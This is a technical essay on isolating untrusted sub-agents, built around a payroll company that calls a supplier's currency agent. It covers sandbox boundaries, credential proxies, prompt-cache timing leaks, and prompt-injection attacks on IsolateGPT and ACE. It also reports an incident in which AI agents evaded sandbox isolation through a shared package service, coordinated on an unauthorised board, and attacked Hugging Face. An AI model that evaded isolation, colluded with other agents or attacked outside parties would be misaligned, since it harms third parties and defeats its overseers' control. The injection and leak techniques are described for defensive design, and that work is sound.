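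gVisor is an open-source sandbox that puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. gVisor's *Security Model* explains how it works. A component called the Sentry intercepts the program's system calls and carries them out with its own code, so the program never passes arguments directly to the host kernel. A separate process, the Gofer, manages the container's files and gives the sandbox access to them on request. The Sentry itself can make only a restricted set of system calls. It cannot create new network sockets on the host unless the operator turns on host networking, and it can open host files only if a setting called `directfs` is on. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to break through this second restriction. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, an escape usually requires several exploits in a chain.

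A virtual machine gives the callee its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices. To escape from either kind, hostile code has to exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware or in the parts of the host that support it.

| Boundary | What it separates | What the callee still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
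| Separate process | Program memory | The kernel, and the files and network that its user account can use |
| Container | Memory, and the view of files, processes and the network | The kernel |
| gVisor | As a container, plus direct access to the host kernel's system calls | The host kernel, indirectly through the Sentry, and the processor |
| MicroVM | The whole operating system | The software that runs the virtual machine, and the processor |

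gVisor's developers argue that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it, and that the code that simulates a device can be more complex than a system call. They have an interest in this comparison, but their argument is sound, if limited. The table therefore should not be read as ranking microVMs the safest. For the payroll company, either gVisor or a microVM is a reasonable choice for untrusted code, and a plain container is weaker than both.

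None of the four reliably prevents leaks through shared hardware, such as the changes in speed that Lampson described. gVisor generally offers no protection against them. One example is L1TF, a processor flaw that code in one virtual machine could exploit against another running on the same processor core. Sandboxes that use the same file can also share host memory, and gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that side channels, meaning leaks through effects such as timing, remain possible. If this risk matters, the company can run the currency agent on a machine that holds no payroll data.

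### Files, network and credentials

A sandbox can leak data even when it works as designed. For example, a program in gVisor can normally read the files made available to it and connect to the network. If the payroll company mounts its payroll folder in the sandbox, the currency agent can read the folder and send its contents elsewhere.

Perot and Chen asked an agent in a gVisor sandbox for a picture of a website. The agent's chat window could not display the image, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with the address. This was harmless because the picture showed a public web page, but the agent could have done the same with a doctor's certificate. The sandbox did not block the upload because its settings allowed the connection.

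The company therefore has to decide separately what the callee may open, which addresses it may contact and which credentials it may use. Settings for one currency call could look like this:

```
program      the supplier's package, installed inside a sandbox
files        none from the payroll machine
environment  no variables from the payroll application
network      the company's proxy only
proxy        permits exchange-rate lookups and model calls,
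             and adds the key for each
input        the request, as plain text
output       at most 100 characters
limits       10 seconds, 512 MB of memory
afterwards   delete the sandbox
```

The proxy is a small program that the company runs outside the sandbox. When the currency agent asks for a rate, the proxy checks the address, adds the key and forwards the request. The agent can use the key for this purpose but cannot copy it. According to Perot and Chen, the assistant IronClaw handles API keys this way. The strict wrapper withholds the caller's credential service, but this protects only the credentials that ADK manages. Hostile code will also look for keys in files and environment variables.

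The network rule must cover the company's internal network as well as the internet. A payroll database may accept connections from any office machine, on the assumption that only employees' programs run there. According to gVisor, an attacker that can reach a vulnerable service on the host doesn't need to escape the container. Some model providers also store files or fetch web pages on request, so the proxy should allow only ordinary model calls.

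If the supplier owns the permitted exchange-rate server, even a strict network rule cannot stop the currency agent from sending that server any data the agent has.

For some tasks the company can turn the network off. The search for ledger entries that add up to a disputed total needs only the ledger and some computing time. If the supplier's code runs without a network connection or a remote model, and its answer goes only to the caller, the ledger can stay confidential even though the callee reads all of it. This comes close to Lampson's total isolation because gVisor or a virtual machine can now handle the program's system calls inside the boundary. Lampson considered total isolation impractical in 1973. Adam and colleagues point out that a blanket ban on network access also blocks useful work, and that users are likely to turn the ban off. An agent that needs live exchange rates, for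 example, can't work without network access.

By default, OpenClaw creates one container for each agent, so a file that the currency agent leaves behind after one call could still be there for the next. Setting the scope to `session` gives each session its own container, while `shared` lets several agents use the same one. An agent without its own login profile can also fall back on the default agent's, so it may still have credentials even if the developer left them out of its configuration.

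Once the callee runs in the sandbox, it no longer shares Python objects with the wrapper, so the wrapper sends the request as text and reads text back. The wrapper should use a plain data format such as JSON and then apply the checks on the reply described earlier. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, would be dangerous because loading a pickled reply can run code from it in the payroll application.

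### Where the control loop runs

OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the guide to a beta feature of its Agents SDK, describes how to separate an agent's control loop from the work the loop starts. The "harness" contains the loop, model calls, approvals and logs. The "compute" environment is a sandbox where the agent edits files and runs commands.

When the harness runs outside the sandbox, a command that goes wrong inside the sandbox cannot change the audit log or approve its own next step. OpenAI notes that developers can run the harness inside the sandbox for a prototype, but this puts the agent's controls inside the same boundary as the commands the model chooses.

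The payroll case has two control loops. The payroll assistant's loop belongs outside the sandbox, along with the employee's data and the company's keys. The supplier's whole package belongs inside, including the currency agent's loop, which the company has no more reason to trust than the rest. If a developer sandboxes only the agent's commands and loads its loop into the payroll application, the supplier's code runs in the caller's process.

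OpenAI's settings also distinguish a new sandbox from a reused one. A "manifest" lists the files, storage and environment variables that a new sandbox starts with. If the developer passes in a running sandbox or the saved state of an old one, the SDK uses that instead, and its contents may differ from the manifest. For a clean-room call, the company needs to create a new sandbox each time and not start it from a saved copy of the last one.

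Perot and Chen built a larger setup to show that gVisor could run all the parts of an agent system. They put three agents, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, in separate gVisor sandboxes. A fourth sandbox ran the server that provided models to all three, and a fifth ran a chat server for the agents and their user. Hermes Agent also had separate sandboxes for its web browser and for the code it wrote. Perot and Chen call the setup contrived. They turned off some authentication for simplicity but advise against doing so in real use.

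For a practical system, they recommend running the agent's core program in a sandbox and keeping the credentials and the program that controls which actions are allowed outside it, so that the agent cannot rewrite its own rules. They describe gVisor as "necessary, but not sufficient", because it does not determine what to isolate or what each sandbox may access.

The three agents also shared a chat server and a model server. The chat server was meant to let them communicate, so their separate sandboxes did not keep one agent's messages out of another's context. A model server can also reveal information about one user to another, though it isn't meant to.

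### Timing leaks from prompt caches

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate values for each token. Many providers briefly store these values and reuse them if a later prompt begins with the same text. This prompt caching makes the answer start sooner. If two customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at the beginning of the other's prompt and time the response, and a fast start suggests that the guess was right.

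In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. In the basic test, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second prompt that shared the first 95% of it, and measured how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 times for entirely new prompts. To find out who shared a cache, they sent the two prompts from the same account, from two accounts in one organisation, or from unrelated accounts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if the chance of such a result without caching was below one in 100 million.

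Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache, including users of one OpenAI embedding model. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations. OpenAI fixed the embedding model.

The test did no better than chance on short prompts. Gu and colleagues also could not find a workable way for an attacker to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time. One more matching token hardly changes the response time, a wrong guess ruins every guess after it, and each guess is itself cached, which spoils a second measurement. They suggest that an attack may be easier on a known template with gaps for personal information.

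The payroll assistant's prompt could be such a template. If its instructions contain `{salary}` near the beginning, followed by several pages of fixed text, someone who knows the instructions could try one salary after another. A wrong guess would match only the text before the salary, while the right one would match all the pages after it too. That should be much easier to detect than a difference of a single token.

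Anthropic and OpenAI now say that they do not share caches between organisations. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, workspaces within an organisation do not share caches on Anthropic's own API either. A supplier that uses its own account should therefore learn nothing about the payroll company's prompts from either provider's cache.

The remaining risk arises when the currency agent runs on the payroll company's account. If its model calls use the same Anthropic workspace as the payroll assistant's, they share a cache. The agent could then detect cache hits without timing responses, because Anthropic's responses include the number of tokens read from the cache. The company should give the agent a separate workspace and a key that works only there.

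A separate workspace may not help if the company uses Claude through another cloud service. Anthropic says that caches for its models on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock are separated only by organisation, while Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* says that each cache belongs to a single project. Whichever is correct, the company can avoid the problem by caching only the fixed instructions and placing the salary after them. Anthropic stores prompts only up to the points that the developer marks, and it already recommends putting fixed text first to reduce costs.

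Cached prompts also outlast a temporary session. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes after the last use by default, or an hour at the developer's request. When OpenAI announced prompt caching, it said cached prompts would typically last five to ten minutes, and an hour at most.

### Services that several agents share

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

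The agents ran in separate sandboxes, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them completely from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack. The board used an internal service that supplied software packages to all the agents. As METR understands it, the service was not explicitly designed to keep different users' activity separate or to prevent them from communicating.

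METR's data was missing a small part of the communication, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read in full. OpenAI could also remove information from the report, although METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions except where noted. These limits affect the finer detail more than the main finding, because METR had a copy of the messages themselves.

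The incident shows that separate sandboxes do not isolate agents that can use the same service. If one user's activity can change what another user sees, the service can carry messages, whatever its intended purpose. Lampson's transitivity rule covers this case because it requires every service a confined program uses to be trusted or confined. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and looked for ways around them, with no hostile supplier involved.

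A currency agent that runs for a few seconds has much less opportunity to find a route outside its session than agents that ran for days with powerful tools. But a hostile supplier could plan such a route in advance and build it into the package. If all the callee's sandboxes use the same package store, log service or temporary file store, one call could leave information there for the next, even though each call starts with a new session in a new sandbox. Information from a call about one employee could then reach a call about another.

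The best remedy is to give the callee no shared services. The company can install the currency agent's packages before the call, so the agent has no reason to contact a package store. If several callees need the same service, each should have its own copy, or the service should separate their activity as strictly as it would for rival customers. Read-only access may not be enough, because a service such as a prompt cache can reveal one user's activity to another without storing a message from either.

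The company can test whether one call affects another by running two programs in separate sandboxes. The first uses every service it can reach and leaves a different made-up phrase wherever a service accepts text. The second records everything it can observe. The company then repeats the test with the first sandbox idle. If the second program's records differ between the two runs by more than normal variation, one call can affect what another observes.

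The table applies these results to a currency agent that the supplier delivers as a code package. "Session isolation" means the strict wrapper running in the payroll application. "Process isolation" means a gVisor sandbox or microVM with the settings given earlier, called by a framework that still shares its session. None of the three arrangements covers the supplier's own records.

| Route to the caller's data | Session isolation alone | Process isolation alone | Both |
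|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and state that the framework passes on | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Memory of the payroll application | Open | Closed, apart from data the framework sends | Closed |
| Files and environment variables on the payroll machine | Open | Closed, unless the company mounts or passes them | Closed, unless the company mounts or passes them |
| Company credentials | Open to code that searches for them | Closed, unless the framework forwards them | Closed; the proxy adds the keys |
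| Internal network | Open | Closed by the network rule | Closed by the network rule |
| The supplier's own server | Open, for anything the code can find | Open, for anything the framework shares | Open, but the callee has only the request |
| Bugs in the host kernel | Open | Much harder to reach | Much harder to reach |
| Timing through shared hardware | Open | Open on a shared machine | Open on a shared machine |
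| Prompt cache | Open if both agents use one workspace | Open if both agents use one workspace | Open until the callee has its own workspace |
| Services shared with other agents | Open | Open if the network rule allows them | Open if the network rule allows them |

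## What isolation costs, and the designs in between

Suppose the employee says that she needs a figure for her March payslip and that the company always uses the month-end exchange rate for payslips. Later she asks what 2,400 US dollars comes to in euros. A currency agent that shares the conversation can find the rule about rates. A clean-room callee receives only the amount and the two currencies, so it uses today's rate, and format checks don't catch the error.

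Isolation can therefore make a callee less accurate. It can also make a task slower and more expensive if each isolated agent needs extra model calls to work out what to do.

### A trusted hub between isolated apps

Wu, Roesner and colleagues measured some of these costs in *ISOLATEGPT* (2024). They built IsolateGPT, an assistant that runs each third-party app in isolation, and compared it with VanillaGPT, a version they built with the same features but with all the apps sharing one context.

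IsolateGPT gives each app a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model and memory. The operating system limits what the process can do, and the app can contact only its own internet domain. A trusted "hub" sits between the spokes and the user. It contains a planner, which is a language model, a memory of all the user's conversations, and an operator, which is ordinary code that passes messages. Suppose the user wants to email a file from a cloud drive:

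1. The hub's planner reads the request and the apps' descriptions, and chooses the email app.
2. The hub finds the data that the email app seems to need, shows it to the user and asks for permission to pass it on.
3. The email app's model makes its own plan and finds that it needs a file. It has a general list of possible functions, but the list does not reveal which apps the user has installed.
4. The email spoke asks the hub for the file function. The hub returns the required message format and a temporary identifier that hides the other app's name.
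5. The hub checks whether the request fits its own plan, asks the user, and relays the message to the cloud drive's spoke. The file comes back the same way, again with the user's permission.
6. The user confirms the email before the app sends it.

Users can give permission once, for a session or permanently, but they cannot permanently allow irreversible actions such as sending email. Code can check a date or a whole number, but a person has to check free text because Wu and colleagues knew of no foolproof way to detect malicious instructions.

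IsolateGPT separates apps from one another, but it does not make clean-room calls, because each spoke normally keeps its memory between queries. A currency agent in a spoke could therefore build up a history of the employee's conversions. Wu and colleagues mention a possible private mode in which a spoke starts without earlier context.

#### Attacks on the two versions

The researchers ran 1,598 attacks. Most came from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools, and the other 544 tried to steal data from the assistant's memory. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Many of the others failed because GPT-4 detected the planted instruction. Attacks that stole data from one app and sent it out through another had two steps, and the model had to comply with both. The first step worked about 40% of the time, and when it did, the second worked about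 80% of the time.

On IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks got far enough to trigger a permission request, and each request carried a warning. Whether the attack then went ahead depended on the user. Wu and colleagues assumed that users refuse when they see a warning, but did not test this. They also measured the warnings only on attacks. If harmless requests often carried the same warning, users would probably start to ignore it.

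In one IsolateGPT case study, a user gives a health app her contact details and mentions recent heart surgery, then asks a travel app to book a flight. VanillaGPT passes the information about her surgery to the travel app. IsolateGPT asks her permission first. If she refuses, the travel app receives neither her health information nor her contact details, so she has to enter her name and email address again. A permission dialog that let her choose which fields to share would avoid most of this retyping.

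### Time, money and completed tasks

Wu and colleagues also compared the two versions on 103 queries without attacks. They scored queries that needed no app by how similar the answer was to the expected text, and the rest by the share of final answers that were correct.

| Query type | Queries | Score, shared context | Score, isolated | Average time, shared context | Average time, isolated | Extra time |
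|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps that work independently | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

The paper emphasises that the extra time was under 30% for about three-quarters of the queries. That figure depends on the mix of queries, and 62 of the 103 used one app or none. For an assistant that regularly combines several agents, the extra time should be closer to that in the last two rows. These times also exclude any wait for the user, because the researchers had the program grant every permission automatically.

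Nearly all of the delay came from planning and searching memory, which the hub does once and each spoke repeats. Running the apps took only a few thousandths of a second in either version. In the tests with several independent apps, the spokes accounted for 80% of the additional time and the hub for 17%. The payroll company's strict wrapper has no hub planner and sends a request that needs hardly any planning, so a currency conversion should be delayed less than the table shows.

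Wu and colleagues started new spokes for every query and expect a real system to be faster because it would reuse them. However, a clean-room call cannot get this speedup because it has to start again each time.

In a sample of about ten queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. All of these figures come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and today's models are faster and cheaper. The ratios may hold for newer models better than the times in seconds do, because they mostly reflect the additional model calls.

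The equal scores are weak evidence about what happens when context is missing. In the one-app test, the assistant had to type a given string with a typewriter app. In the test with independent apps, it had 26 apps that each typed a single letter. In the remaining tests, it had to answer questions about tables of data and extract details from an email. Each query seems to have contained everything the task needed, unlike the employee's payslip case, where the important fact was in an earlier message.

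### Attacks through the hub, and ACE

A year later, *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious app could still harm other apps through IsolateGPT's hub. The paper demonstrated three attacks but did not report how often each succeeds.

The first two attacks used an app's output, which a model in the hub read before deciding what to do next. In one, a ride-hailing app claimed that all the fare calculators had been compromised, and IsolateGPT stopped before running an honest competitor. In the other, the app's reply contained an instruction to report a higher fare for the competitor, and IsolateGPT gave the user the false figure. Wu and colleagues had found that isolation prevented nearly the same attack when the false fare came from the app's instructions to its own model, rather than from its reply as in Li and colleagues' test.

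In the third attack, the app's description included an instruction to leave out the competitor, and the hub's planner followed it. Wu and colleagues had assumed that an app store would review descriptions, although their threat model also covers apps that users install from elsewhere.

ACE, which stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, removes both routes. Applied to the currency conversion, it would work like this:

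1. A first model reads only the employee's request. It has no list of installed agents, so it invents the functions it needs, such as `ExchangeRate`, and writes a short program that uses them.
2. A second model looks for installed agents that can do the job of `ExchangeRate`. It judges each agent separately, so one supplier's description cannot exclude another supplier.
3. A program compares the possible plans. It rejects any that would send data to an agent without clearance for it, and prefers a plan that needs fewer privileges.
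4. ACE runs the chosen agent in its own container, with only the data and access that the plan gives it. The reply goes into the program as a number, and no model reads it.

Like CaMeL, ACE writes its program before any untrusted data arrives. It replaces many of IsolateGPT's permission requests with fixed rules, but the user has to label sensitive data correctly, and ACE cannot detect a leak of unlabelled data.

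None of InjecAgent's 1,054 original attacks made ACE run an attacker's tool. ACE's best combination of models completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. Most failures happened in the second step, where ACE found the right tool in only 82.1% of cases. The main results don't include an unprotected agent for comparison, so some of these tasks might have failed with an unprotected agent too.

ACE also handles only one query at a time. If the employee follows her conversion with "and in pounds?", the first model has no earlier message to take the amount from. Li and colleagues leave such exchanges to future work.

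### Proposals to share more in ADK

Developers who use ADK's `AgentTool` have complained about the same gap. The GitHub discussion *AgentTool do not persist memory* began with the complaint that a callee handles follow-up questions badly because each call loses the context of the last. A user learned there that the missing memory is "by design". Several developers have since proposed ways to share more.

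#### Keeping the callee's history

On GitHub, ThibaultScalbert (2025) proposed a `persist_memory` setting that stores the callee's Runner and session and reuses them for later calls in the same conversation. An automated reviewer pointed out that the program would never delete the stored Runners. A later version of the proposal includes a cache that drops the least recently used Runners when full. As of September 2025, Google had not merged the proposal.

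With this setting, a currency agent could answer "and in pounds?" because it would still have the 2,400-dollar figure. But the payroll assistant has that figure in its own session and can send it again. The setting would let a supplier link all the requests in one conversation, and a planted instruction from the first call could affect the second. Deletion would depend on when the cache filled up, which may be long after the task has ended.

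#### Reusing the caller's services

The Java version of `AgentTool` gives the callee new session, memory and artifact services and none of the caller's plugins, so it isolates files and plugins more strictly than the Python version does. A GitHub proposal by voborl00 (2025), open as of December 2025, would let developers supply existing services and plugins instead.

fedorovychh, in *Hard-coded new InMemoryRunner(...) prevents injection and custom runner implementations*, objects that the Java code always creates its own Runner, so that state can reset unexpectedly when another part of the system manages the session. The GitHub issue suggests letting developers supply the Runner. It also suggests calling the language model directly when a task needs only one response, which would be cheaper and would create no session at all.

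If the payroll company used voborl00's option to pass in its own memory service, the currency agent could search last year's tax questions. But the company could use the same option to pass in an empty artifact service or a logging plugin that holds no employee data. It could then build much of the strict wrapper without replacing `AgentTool`. The proposal could therefore weaken isolation or make it easier to implement, depending on what the company passes in.

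Separate session identifiers also make it harder to trace an error or collect statistics across agents, so mattmcc-attest proposed giving the callee's session the same identifier as the caller's. The payroll company can avoid sharing the identifier by keeping a private table that matches each temporary session to the conversation that started it.

#### Copying the conversation

GiulioCMSanto's proposal would copy the earlier conversation into the callee's new session when a developer asks for it. The copy would include what the user and the assistant wrote, but leave out tool calls, tool results, state changes and the model's private reasoning. In the payroll case, the currency agent would receive the messages about medical leave and any reply in which the assistant had mentioned the salary, but not the salary lookup.

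GiulioCMSanto gives a reason for wanting this, drawn from a manual test in which a main agent asked another agent to turn a user's wishes into search filters. The callee treated firm requirements as preferences unless it was given the conversation. The test was informal, with no error rates. The project's automated assistant asked for the set-up and the logs, and the proposal was still open in June 2026 with a failing type check.

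Even if the result is typical, it does not show that the callee needed the whole conversation. The test compared the full history only with the original request, not with a better one, such as one that listed requirements and preferences separately.

The automated assistant recommended accepting the change because it preserved ADK's "isolated-by-design" default. Other projects offer similar options. CloudWeGo documents one in Eino that passes the caller's full chat history to an agent used as a tool. In March 2026, Microsoft merged a change by giles17 (2026) that lets such an agent share its caller's session in the Python version of Microsoft Agent Framework. These options are useful for trusted agents, but a security review has to check whether a developer has switched one on for a supplier's agent.

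### When less history helps

A longer history is not always better for the callee. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents* describes a road-traffic query that returns thousands of rows, which would take up context in every later turn if they stayed in the conversation. That example is practical advice rather than a measurement, but a case study in *IsolateGPT* illustrates how irrelevant context can distract a model. Wu and colleagues installed one app that told the model to treat every query as a prompt for fiction and another that told it to diagnose symptoms factually. When a user reported tiredness and pain, VanillaGPT, which does not isolate apps, mixed a story with a diagnosis. IsolateGPT used only the medical app and gave a straightforward answer.

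Isolation can also use fewer tokens. Suppose the payroll conversation is 10,000 tokens long and the currency agent makes three model calls, each including the whole prompt. Sharing the conversation adds 30,000 input tokens to a task whose request might take 50. IsolateGPT used more tokens than VanillaGPT because it planned everything twice, which a simple clean-room call does not do.

Whether history helps therefore depends on the task, and a company can test this on its own tasks. The payroll company could take 100 past requests with known answers, replace the real data with invented data, and run the callee on each with the bare request, with the full conversation, and with a carefully written request. It should use the same model throughout and record the errors, tokens and delay. If the carefully written request does as well as the full conversation, the company has no reason to share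 the conversation.

### Four designs in between

The payroll company has several ways to restore the missing rule about month-end rates without sharing the whole session.

#### A summary written by the caller

The payroll assistant could write, "Convert 2,400 US dollars to euros for a March payslip. The month-end rate is required." This restores the purpose and the rule, but the supplier also learns that the amount is somebody's pay. The assistant's model might also add the medical leave or change "required" to "preferred". Using a separate model that receives only selected fields, like the minimiser described earlier, reduces the risk of disclosing the leave but not the risk of altering the rule.

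For a need that the company can foresee, a fixed field is safer. A field called `required_rate_date` makes clear that the date is mandatory, and the company can require the reply to include the date the callee used. The more values the field accepts, the more data a request can carry. If it accepts any day of the past year, the most one request can carry rises from 23.1 bits to 31.6, which is enough for an arbitrary nine-digit ID number. Accepting only the last 12 month-ends keeps the limit to 26.7 bits, too few for such a number.

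#### Selected state values

If the assistant has saved the month of the payslip in state, the company can add that one value to the strict wrapper's allow-list.

Copying a value avoids the errors a model can make when rewriting it. But the callee gets the fact without the reason for it, so it may fail to use `payslip_month` to choose the exchange rate. The company also has to restrict what each value can contain, because a value called `notes` could hold the entire medical conversation. A separate list for each callee is sensible, since a leave-appeal agent may need a date that the currency agent does not.

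#### References that the callee cannot open

The caller can also send a placeholder instead of a value. An outside agent could draft the leave appeal with markers such as `{DIAGNOSIS}` and `{RETURN_DATE}`, and the payroll company's code would fill them in when the letter came back. CaMeL and FIDES use variables similarly, but to keep untrusted text from a model rather than private text from a callee.

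The supplier learns that a diagnosis exists but not what it is. The company can also hide the fact that there is one by offering the same list of markers for every letter. The callee can place the marker for the diagnosis in the right sentence, but it cannot reason about the hidden value, for example to argue that 12 weeks is a normal recovery time for that operation.

In ADK, `after_tool_callback` is a convenient place to make this substitution. Google says this function can change a tool's result before the model receives it, so it could store a salary elsewhere and return only a name that stands for it. The callee must be prevented from looking up that name, which its code could do with the default `AgentTool`.

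#### Follow-up questions through a mediator

The company may not be able to predict what a callee will need. It can let the callee ask, as IsolateGPT's hub does, but restrict the questions to a fixed list:

```
answers = {}
repeat up to 3 times:
    reply = clean_room_call(request, answers)
    if reply is a valid conversion:
        return reply
    if reply.question not in ["RATE_DATE", "ROUNDING_RULE"]:
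        return CONVERSION_FAILED
    answers[reply.question] = company_answer(reply.question)
return CONVERSION_FAILED
```

Each attempt is a new clean-room call that includes the original request and any answers so far, so the callee does not need a lasting session. The mediator is ordinary code, and the callee can choose a question but not write its own. A demand for the employee's ID number would end the call.

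This restores facts only when the callee asks for them. A hostile callee will ask every permitted question, so the company should assume the supplier can learn every answer on the list. Each question also requires another run of the callee, and if the company's code cannot answer it, the employee has to wait and respond.

The table compares the four designs for the two payroll tasks.

| Design | What the supplier learns | What the callee gets back | What it still lacks |
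|---|---|---|---|
| Summary written by the caller | Whatever the summary contains, including anything added by mistake | The purpose of the task and its requirements | Details that the summary leaves out or changes |
| Selected state values | The exact values on the list | Reliable facts, such as the payslip month | The reasons behind them |
| References it cannot open | That a certain kind of data may exist | The ability to put private data in the right place | The ability to reason about the data |
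| Follow-up questions through a mediator | The answers to all permitted questions, if it is hostile | Facts that the first request left out | Anything outside the fixed list |

The currency agent needs only the fixed date field. For the leave appeal, the company could combine markers for the employee's name and dates with a short medical summary she has read and approved. The letter might be weaker than one based on her whole file, and she can best judge whether a stronger letter is worth disclosing more.
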